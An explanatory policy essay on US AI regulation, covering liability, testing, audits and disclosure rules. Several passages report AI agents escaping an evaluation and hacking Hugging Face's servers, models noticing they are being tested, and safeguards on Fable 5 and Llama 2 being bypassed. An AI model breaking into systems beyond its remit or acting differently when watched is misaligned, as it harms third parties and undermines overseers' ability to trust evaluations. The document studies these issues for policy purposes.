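Hawley also argued that the threat of litigation changes behaviour, and asked how IBM would like to face a lawsuit for $100 billion, roughly what the company was worth at the time. A larger claim would hardly have been a stronger deterrent, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

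Take a firm worth $10 billion whose work carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion a year.

But the firm can lose only what it is worth, so the most it can expect to pay is

$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million a year.

Now suppose that better security would cost $50 million a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy it. Under strict liability, however, it would save the firm only $5 million a year, so an owner who looked only at the money would refuse. A negligence rule gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive. A court would probably find the firm careless for refusing, while buying the security would free it from all liability. But that would save the firm only $10 million, far less than the security costs.

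So liability alone does not give this firm enough incentive to prevent the accident. The gap depends on how much a firm is worth. A firm worth $500 billion would expect to pay half of the harm it caused, and Google's parent company could in principle pay all of it. The problem is worst for young laboratories that train powerful models before they have much to lose.

One response is compulsory insurance. If the law required the firm to carry $100 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $50 million, just enough to pay for the security. Keith's panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. But insurers would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and in late 2025 some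 of them asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Price-Anderson Act also caps what the industry pays, so the public bears some of the largest losses.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, after small accidents that could have been catastrophes. If the firm's carelessness also caused ten small accidents a year, an extra $100 million for each would bring its annual bill to $1 billion, the full expected harm. This only works if small accidents happen before the disaster. American courts might also refuse to award such large sums, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. If each accident did $1 million of damage, these awards would be a hundred times the harm.

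The most convincing reply is that the same precautions often prevent both large and small accidents. Suppose the firm also runs a 1-in-50 chance each year of a $5 billion accident, which it could pay for in full, and the same security would halve that risk too. The security then saves the firm $50 million from the smaller accident and $5 million from the larger one, so the firm buys it. Precautions could well overlap in this way for hacking, where the controls that stop an agent from breaking into one company's servers would also stop it from breaking into a power grid. They are less likely to overlap for help with a biological weapon, which may have no smaller version for a company to learn from.

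### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. By its final version, developers had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The duty to take reasonable care was a negligence standard, and the bill gave private victims no new right to sue for such harms. The attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

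Not all the companies objected to liability. Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill if he amended it. It preferred to let developers choose their own precautions and be held liable if a catastrophe followed, with courts considering the quality of those precautions. It did not want the state to dictate precautions and punish companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of its proposals, and on August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

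The same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models, because they affect national security, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talented people out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill. Musk supported the bill.

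Meta's objection had more to do with liability. It feared that developers of open-weight models would be held responsible for what other people did with altered copies. The final text shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model. This did little to address Meta's concern, because less expensive alterations did not shift responsibility, and Harris's group had removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for $800.

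Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He criticized the bill's choice of which models to cover, not the idea that developers should pay for catastrophes, so the veto is weak evidence that the bill failed because of liability. But the state laws that followed are mostly about disclosure, and California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

### Illinois SB 3444 and the RISE Act

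In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for the worst disasters, and soon afterwards it reported that Anthropic opposed the bill. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February, according to PPC Land (2026). It applied to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. It covered cases in which a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

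To earn this protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protocol had to describe how the developer assessed foreseeable critical harms, what thresholds it used, what it did to reduce the risks and whether outsiders checked its work. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

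OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually consider a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous.

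The threshold makes the bill hard to defend even on OpenAI's terms. A careless developer would have to pay if its model killed 99 people but not if it killed 100. The protection also begins at $1 billion in damage, so it would cover a $5 billion accident that the $10 billion firm could pay for in full. Liability for that accident gave the firm enough reason to buy better security. A supporter could say that a trillion-dollar disaster would bankrupt most developers anyway, so the victims lose little and the public gains a safety protocol, but that argument doesn't cover accidents the developer could pay for.

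Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which required safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents. The bill also made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Munis did not report a similar clause for catastrophes, so the two companies' disagreement over catastrophes was apparently about whether to weaken existing law, not whether to strengthen it.

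OpenAI may have since changed its position on liability. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed in June, apparently OpenAI's, supported liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor. The reviewers considered this the hardest part to define precisely, because the framework stated a principle but no standard that a court could use.

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which offered a less generous safe harbor than the one in Illinois. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how a model was trained and specified. It covered mistakes AI makes when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses it to serve a client. To gain protection, the developer would have to publish information about the model's training data, evaluations,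 instructions and known weaknesses, and keep it up to date. The developer would lose that protection if it acted recklessly or dishonestly.

The RISE Act is better than SB 3444 because an injured patient could still sue the doctor, who would have the information needed to judge when to trust the tool. But it may be unfair to doctors. A doctor can read that a model sometimes gets doses wrong without being able to tell which doses are wrong, and the developer would have less financial reason to fix the errors.

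### Agents and the SAFE AI Act

Most liability law starts from something a person or company did wrong. It is harder to apply to AI agents because they can do damage that nobody intended or asked for. Keith's panel discussed the attack on Hugging Face, which raised doubts about whether OpenAI had isolated its training system properly, watched its agents and reacted quickly enough. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the audience lawyers would pursue the company, not the model.

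Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 respond to such cases. On October 1, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reported that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

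The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined in November, mainly covers federal standards and testing, but its draft also has a liability clause. Hashim and colleagues call the clause ambitious and report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would be strict liability if developers could not avoid liability by proving that they were careful.

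The choice of rule would determine what Hugging Face had to prove. In an ordinary negligence case, it would need evidence that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and most of that evidence is inside OpenAI. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, someone would also have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its agents could hack. On a strict reading of the SAFE AI clause, proving that the agents broke in and did damage would be enough, and OpenAI has largely admitted that they did.

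As Hashim and colleagues describe the clause, "unintended" seems to exclude harm from a model that follows a criminal's instructions, and "third parties" seems to exclude the developer's own customers. These limits are sensible, since a criminal can share the blame and a customer can negotiate a contract, while Hugging Face had no dealings with the experiment. But the clause doesn't address the judgment-proof problem. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs emphasized civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Those powers would matter most where the threat of paying damages is too weak.

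The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants state law to impose strict liability for catastrophes. The model bill it published in July is almost the opposite of SB 3444 and would let victims sue, individually or as a class, without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, and developers could not use contracts to make others cover their losses.

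### Why liability divides the parties more than disclosure

Before a disclosure rule takes effect, a company can estimate what it will spend on staff to write reports, lawyers to check them, and fines. Damages under a liability law are limited only by the value of the company, and a jury sets them years later, after serious harm has occurred. An executive therefore has reason to worry more about liability, even if they think an accident is very unlikely.

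Disclosure can also benefit both sides. A report on a model's weaknesses helps the hospital that buys it and is a small burden on the developer, especially if it already publishes one. Liability mostly moves a loss from one party to another. If the developer doesn't pay the patient's $1 million, the hospital, the doctor or the patient must bear the loss, and each benefits from a different rule. AI companies' positions also differ. OpenAI can watch how customers use its models, while a developer of open-weight models can't, and IBM's customers include the banks that would face lawsuits under the law IBM preferred.

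Legislators can compromise on disclosure by requiring shorter reports or letting companies leave out trade secrets. They can also compromise on liability by capping damages or requiring insurance, but someone still has to bear any loss above the cap. The two subjects are hard to separate because a developer that publishes an honest account of a danger gives future claimants evidence that it knew about the danger. Unless the law protects such disclosures, the developer has a reason to disclose as little as possible.

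## Testing and outside audits

A developer finds it harder to keep quiet about a danger when outsiders are looking for it too. Testing was probably the most popular idea of 2023, but a law can't simply order somebody to "test the models". It has to settle five things:

1. The object. A tester can examine a model's abilities, the safeguards that keep people from misusing those abilities, or the company's own practices.
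2. The tester, who may work for the developer, for a firm that the developer hires, or for the government.
3. The timing, which could be before the company uses the model internally, before release, or at fixed intervals.
4. The standard that separates a pass from a fail.
5. The consequence of failing, which could be anything from a line in a report to a ban.

In 2023 people agreed mainly on what to test for. The July White House pledge listed help with weapons, hacking and self-replication, and few people objected to testing for any of them. They agreed much less on how testing should work, including who should do it. Marcus wanted independent scientists to do the checking, while IBM would have let companies assess their own high-risk uses. Altman told the Senate that a model should have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself onto other computers,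 and that independent experts should confirm the results. He came closer than any other executive to describing a full testing rule, but he didn't say what results would count as passing.

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation sees their idea as a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act.

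A company could keep a promise of outside testing even if outsiders never test the version it releases. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire money or computing power. The center worked with early versions, could not retrain them, and did not have the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI disclosed all this.

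### How a capability test works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The tester describes the feared harm precisely, for example an untrained person stealing files from a medium-sized company.
2. The tester builds a practice network with known flaws and cuts it off from the internet.
3. The model gets tools, instructions and time. Testers often use a version trained not to refuse, because a refusal says nothing about ability.
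4. The tester runs each task many times and counts the successes.
5. The tester compares the score with a threshold, such as what a skilled person can do in a day.

In a test of safeguards, testers try to get the finished product, with its refusals in place, to do the same work. The Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 in effect ran such a test. A regulator needs the results of both kinds of test, because a model can be very good at hacking but well guarded, or mediocre at it but unguarded.

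A capability test can miss an ability simply because the tester stops too early. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a tester who tries ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance. Testers can also give the model worse tools than its later users will have, as happened when other developers built AutoGPT on OpenAI's models. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs sometimes included statements that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

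Testing may itself be dangerous. According to Broadband Breakfast, the evaluation that ended in the attack on Hugging Face prompted models, including one OpenAI had not released, to attempt advanced attacks. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, cited the escape as a reason to pass the act. The escape is a good reason for outside scrutiny, but a law that leads to more hacking tests also needs rules for isolating them.

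### What an audit checks

A third-party audit usually examines the company rather than the model. Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to test whether each model could help with biological weapons and to get a senior executive's approval before release. The auditor asks for records of the past year's releases, interviews the people who ran the tests, and checks whether the executive saw the results before approving each release. If the developer released a model without testing it, the auditor reports the deviation.

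A compliance audit checks whether a company has kept its promises. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether keeping them would make the models safe enough. King compares the two to grading an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question but has to work to judge the argument.

Compliance audits can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. If one developer promises twenty tests before each release and skips one, its auditor reports a failure, while a rival that promises two tests and runs both passes. Over time, companies may learn to promise less. The remedy is to set a legal minimum for what a framework must contain, or to assess whether the framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

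The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out another gap in the audit in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint. The developer would write both the framework and the public report, and would decide what to withhold from the report as a trade secret or a security risk. An auditor who checked only compliance with the framework would have no reason to check whether the report was complete.

### The standards that exist and those that do not

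Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would conduct non-binding evaluations before release, and private organizations certified by CAISI would conduct yearly compliance audits and periodic technical assessments. OpenAI wanted the technical assessments to focus first on what is hard to see from outside, including security, models used internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

The Institute for Security and Technology examined what each provision of the blueprint would need to work. It found disclosure the most workable, because the large laboratories already publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and California's law and the EU's code of practice supply formats that Congress could copy. A 2023 international standard for managing AI inside a company, ISO/IEC 42001, also lets an auditor certify that the company has sensible procedures, but certification gives little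 information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

Laboratories and governments have many tests for hacking and for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, but they have not agreed on a common method. There is no accepted measure for loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The blueprint's evaluations depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. There are no common standards for auditing frontier developers, no scheme for certifying auditors, and very few auditors with the right skills.

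Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), made a similar complaint to Massachusetts legislators. They asked whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, who would keep their work consistent and whether the state should license them. They said compulsory audits were premature until these questions had answers, and that the state should study the matter first.

AI auditing did lack standards and trained auditors, but a study might not produce either. Few people will train to audit frontier models until companies have to hire auditors. The American securities laws of the 1930s required companies to publish audited accounts long before the profession had anything like today's accounting standards, and demand for audits helped produce those standards. Legislators can reasonably require audits early if they treat the first reports as practice. It would be much riskier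 to make a company's legal right to release a model, or its protection from lawsuits, depend on those early results.

The outside audits promised in the White House Accord will provide some of this practice, but each company will write its own standards, so two companies may both pass without meeting the same standard.

Whoever writes the eventual standards will have a lot of influence. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on measurements they supply. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a neutral law based on the industry's own benchmarks would in effect be the industry's law. It accepted that the companies have to take part because they have much of the expertise, but it wanted published methods, independent checks and a public body to make the final decisions.

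### The federal proposals and the Illinois law

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Their June draft had included a voluntary federal testing program, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The bill relies instead on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers:

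- All of them publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending also retain a licensed verifier, who assesses whether their practices are good enough. King adds that the verifier reports every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time.

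The simultaneous report is useful because it gives the developer no chance to soften the findings before officials see them. But as King noticed, the upper tiers still don't cover a laboratory without revenue, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Such a laboratory could spend $20 billion without needing an auditor or a verifier.

The bill's standard for a verifier is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If *B* is the benefit, *H* the damage from a catastrophe and *p* its probability, one natural reading is that the model passes when

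*p* × *H* < *B*.

If a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks the worst accident would cost $1 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of that accident is below 5%. If the developer persuades the verifier that the benefits are twice as large, the limit rises to 10%. Most people would be alarmed by a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar accident, and many of those who would bear the damage would get little of the benefit. The standard at least requires someone to compare the benefits with the risk, but until Commerce adds detail, two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

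A poor assessment would not stop a release by itself. Verifiers who find an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. The secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. The sponsor's summary lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the verification rules, but none for receiving a poor assessment. A company with inadequate precautions but no imminent catastrophic risk could apparently continue as before.

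Trahan announced a revision in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. She published a summary on November 19 but had not released the text of the bill a week later, Broadband Breakfast reported. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision still relies on private verifiers, as the MONITOR Act does, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to their development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

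Testing before internal use is the draft's biggest advantage over the other plans, because a company may run a model in its own laboratory for months before selling it. Its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. A developer that releases a model every two months would release nine in that time. The delay is hard to avoid if the government must first write the standards and hire the evaluators.

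Only the Illinois scheme is already law. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the state's yearly third-party audit as a check on whether companies follow their own safety guidelines and make the disclosures the law requires.

| Scheme | Tester | Timing | Standard | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI for models, private auditors and assessors for companies | Before public release, plus yearly audits and periodic assessments | CAISI's future methods, and the company's framework | No, and a developer may release if CAISI misses its deadline |
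| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Yearly audits, six-monthly assessments | The company's framework, with federal minimum requirements, and "acceptable" mitigation for the largest | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Independent verifiers | Bill text not yet public in late November | No binding federal safety standards | Yes |
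| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Federal safety standards | Yes |
| Illinois law | Private auditor | Yearly | The company's framework and the law's disclosure rules | No |

OpenAI's blueprint and the SAFE AI Act both have the government test models before release, but under the blueprint, a developer that disagreed with CAISI could publish its reasons and release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology called CAISI's role closer to advisory than mandatory. It said this would work for most risks but was weak for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo. It suggested that when CAISI runs out of time, the law could give it a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

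### The Massachusetts dispute of 2026

Companies disagreed most sharply about audits in response to a Massachusetts economic development bill. The state Senate's spending committee had proposed only a commission to consider whether large developers should hire outside auditors, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. On July 23, the same day the FRONTIER Act appeared in Congress, the full state Senate passed the bill with a requirement for independent evaluations. Senator Barry Finegold, who steered the bill through, said in *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) that AI was moving fast and the state had to keep up.

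The requirement appears in detail in an amendment from Senator Rush, which the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) sets out. A large developer would have to do three things:

- At least every 180 days, publish a report on the catastrophic risks from its models, including any internal model much more capable than those it has released.
- Every year, hire an auditor to check its compliance with most of the law's other requirements.
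- At least every 120 days, have an outside evaluator assess the models themselves, including their ability to automate AI research.

The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents. It would have to report whether it disagreed with the company's account of the risks and whether the redactions were justified. This deals with the problem of developers deciding for themselves what to leave out. The evaluator would publish its findings, but, as Ryan notes, the state could not use them to halt AI development.

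Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill, which would require independent model evaluations, the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI wrote to the negotiating committee and to Finegold on August 18 and 19, urging Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The split became national news on September 3 with The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. AI safety groups sided with Anthropic, and Google sided with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

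Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, which checks the brake lights and wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together several times a year. The comparison is fair about the amount of work, but a laboratory may replace its best model several times in a year, whereas a car changes little between inspections.

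Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and each review covers every model released up to that day. If reviews happen every January, a model released in March waits ten months for its review, and by then the company has released five newer ones. With a review every four months, the longest wait is two months. In general, if *T* is the time between reviews and *r* the time between releases, and *T* is a multiple of *r*, the longest wait is *T* − *r* and the average is half of that.

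| Time between reviews | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |

If a company releases a model the day after a review, almost the full interval passes before the next one. This delay matters for evaluations of models, but much less for audits of company practice, because a company's procedures don't change with every release. A yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois, is therefore reasonable for checking procedures but too slow for checking models. Only testing before release removes the delay, since even a review every four months comes after some models are already in use.

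OpenAI's most specific objection was that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. The amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Evaluations could still delay a release indirectly, if the staff preparing it also have to answer an evaluator's questions, or if a company postpones the launch because a critical report is about to come out. That is a smaller problem than Fowler's warning suggests.

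The cost is harder to judge. If an evaluation takes 20 specialists six weeks, at $10,000 each per week, it costs $1.2 million. The amendment's two schedules don't quite match, but a developer that published a risk report every 180 days would apparently need about four evaluations a year, which would cost $4.8 million. That is about 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and almost nothing for OpenAI or Google.

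Finding the specialists would be harder than paying them. On the same assumptions, five developers would need 20 evaluations a year, which would take about 50 people working full time. A federal agency would be recruiting from the same small field.

OpenAI's argument about differing state rules is stronger when applied to testing and audits. If five states each required separate evaluations on separate dates, the same five developers would need about 250 specialists, many of them rewriting nearly the same report. States could avoid this by accepting one another's evaluations. Illinois and Massachusetts conflict little, because the Massachusetts bill includes a similar yearly compliance audit, but companies have good reason to worry about requirements from many more states. OpenAI's blueprint asks for common standards so that one audit would count everywhere, and the July version of the FRONTIER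 Act would have barred new state rules on auditing.

The trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the audits in Congress's June draft could put trade secrets at risk. The Massachusetts amendment would let developers require evaluators to work on company premises and bar them from copying documents. These precautions are sensible, but a company could use them to make a thorough evaluation very slow.

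The bill still needed the agreement of the state House and Governor Maura Healey, whose own version had no AI safeguards. In mid-November it was in a six-member committee from both chambers, which had until January 5, 2027 to finish, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026).

### Auditors whom the developer pays

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Supporters of private verification think competition will keep auditors honest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verifiers, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that only a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology. King expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and Commerce to take away the licences of those that do biased or shoddy work.

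A developer has reason to avoid a verifier that is slow or finds too many problems, so competition for its business could reward leniency as easily as skill. Credit rating agencies competed for the banks' business before 2008 and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. Losing its licence is a serious threat to a verifier, but Commerce would first have to notice the leniency, which is difficult when the accidents that verification is meant to prevent are rare.

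There is good evidence from another industry that changing who pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the central payment may not explain all of the improvement. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk from a model, so rechecking an AI evaluation is harder.

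The Massachusetts amendment would limit but not remove developers' financial influence over evaluators. A developer could pay market rates but could not make payment depend on the result. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and disclose their funding to the attorney general, who would publish standards for them and could rate the quality of their work. The state could also contribute money or arrange a shared fund. The amendment forbids evaluators to depend financially on a developer, but this is hard to avoid with so few clients. An evaluator that worked equally for two developers would lose half its income if either left.

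The July FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers were staying independent of the industry. These reports could reveal a loss of independence after a year or two, but assigning verifiers to developers at random would prevent much of it from the start. Random assignment would also be easy to organize because there are only a few large developers.

### Government testers

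A government evaluator doesn't depend on AI developers for business. The Institute for Security and Technology asked why OpenAI's blueprint relied so heavily on private assessors, which would require a new profession and a certification scheme. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so the institute thought government testing could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

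Another argument for government reviews is that someone testing whether a model can design a biological weapon may need to compare its answers with classified information. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Gottheimer said that outside organizations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA reviews in his bill would cover hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without them if the agency missed its deadline.

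Money is probably not the main obstacle. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. If five developers each released six models a year, that would be more than $3 million per model, before the cost of CAISI's other duties. But the institute warned that people could move back and forth between CAISI and the labs it tests. Managing that risk would require conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods between jobs. CAISI's staff would also need security clearances and arrangements for receiving secret material from other agencies, and many of those arrangements don't yet exist.

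Government testers can also be biased in ways that private ones are not. An evaluator at CAISI doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but works for an administration that was fighting Anthropic in court in 2026. The doubts about the order against Fable 5 would also apply to a secret test. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers share their models with independent evaluators alongside CAISI's review. Congress could add the same provision to the SAFE AI Act without weakening the secretary's power to block a model. A court reviewing a ban could then compare the government's results with a second set.

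## Disclosure to the public and to government

A disclosure rule requires a developer to report information it already has. It is among the least demanding kinds of AI law, because a developer can comply without changing its models, waiting for permission or paying anyone who suffers harm. Disclosure was also the first proposal from the 2023 debates to become binding on developers of frontier models in the United States.

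### Five kinds of disclosure

People who ask AI companies for transparency may want any of five things.

| What the developer discloses | Who would receive it | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| That a person is dealing with AI | Users, and people who see AI-made images or advertisements | Cost, and doubt about how much use of AI should count |
| Training data | The public, including copyright owners, and businesses that build on the model | Trade secrets and copyright suits |
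| Test results | Officials, researchers and customers | Security, because details can help criminals |
| The safety framework | The public | Cost, and the risk of a penalty for breaking it |
| Incidents | A government office, and sometimes the public | Security, and deadlines too short for an investigation |

Telling people they are dealing with AI is the easiest of these disclosures to accept, since a notice costs little and reveals nothing about how a model works. IBM asked for this requirement in 2023, and states have since imposed it in particular settings. New York makes operators of AI companions regularly remind users that they are talking to a bot, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A Pennsylvania law of October 2026, listed by the law firm Sidley, requires advertisers to disclose AI-made content that could mislead buyers about a product.

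The other four depend much more on who receives the information. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards would help an official who wants them repaired but would also help a criminal. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by giving the public a summary and sending the details to a government office.

### Labels and researcher access in 2023

At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal wanted companies to disclose known risks and let independent researchers study their systems. He also suggested scorecards and "nutrition labels" so that companies would compete on safety. Altman liked the idea and said companies should publish test results showing a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a long technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety.

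Shoppers can compare the sugar in two cereals because a regulator sets what the label measures, but no regulator has done this for AI. A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests may be safer than one that refuses 95%, if its developer tested it with harder requests. California and New York let each developer choose its own tests, and neither state's frontier law gives outside researchers a right to data. The reports these laws require are useful, but they fall far short of the labels Blumenthal had in mind.

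### The reporting duty in Biden's executive order

Biden's order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about

- training runs that they had planned or begun, and how they protected them from theft;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
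- the results of red-team tests.

The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. None of this information was made public. When reporting started in January 2024, the Commerce Department would not name the companies that had to comply, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*.

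The administration relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president collect information about industry and make companies give priority to defence contracts. Industry groups objected that a government review would slow innovation, but the order gave officials no power to hold back a model. A stronger objection was that Congress had written the act to keep factories supplying the military, not to supervise software indefinitely. The administration could answer that a model able to help design weapons does affect national defence. No court settled the question before Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never took effect.

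### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains these main duties:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.
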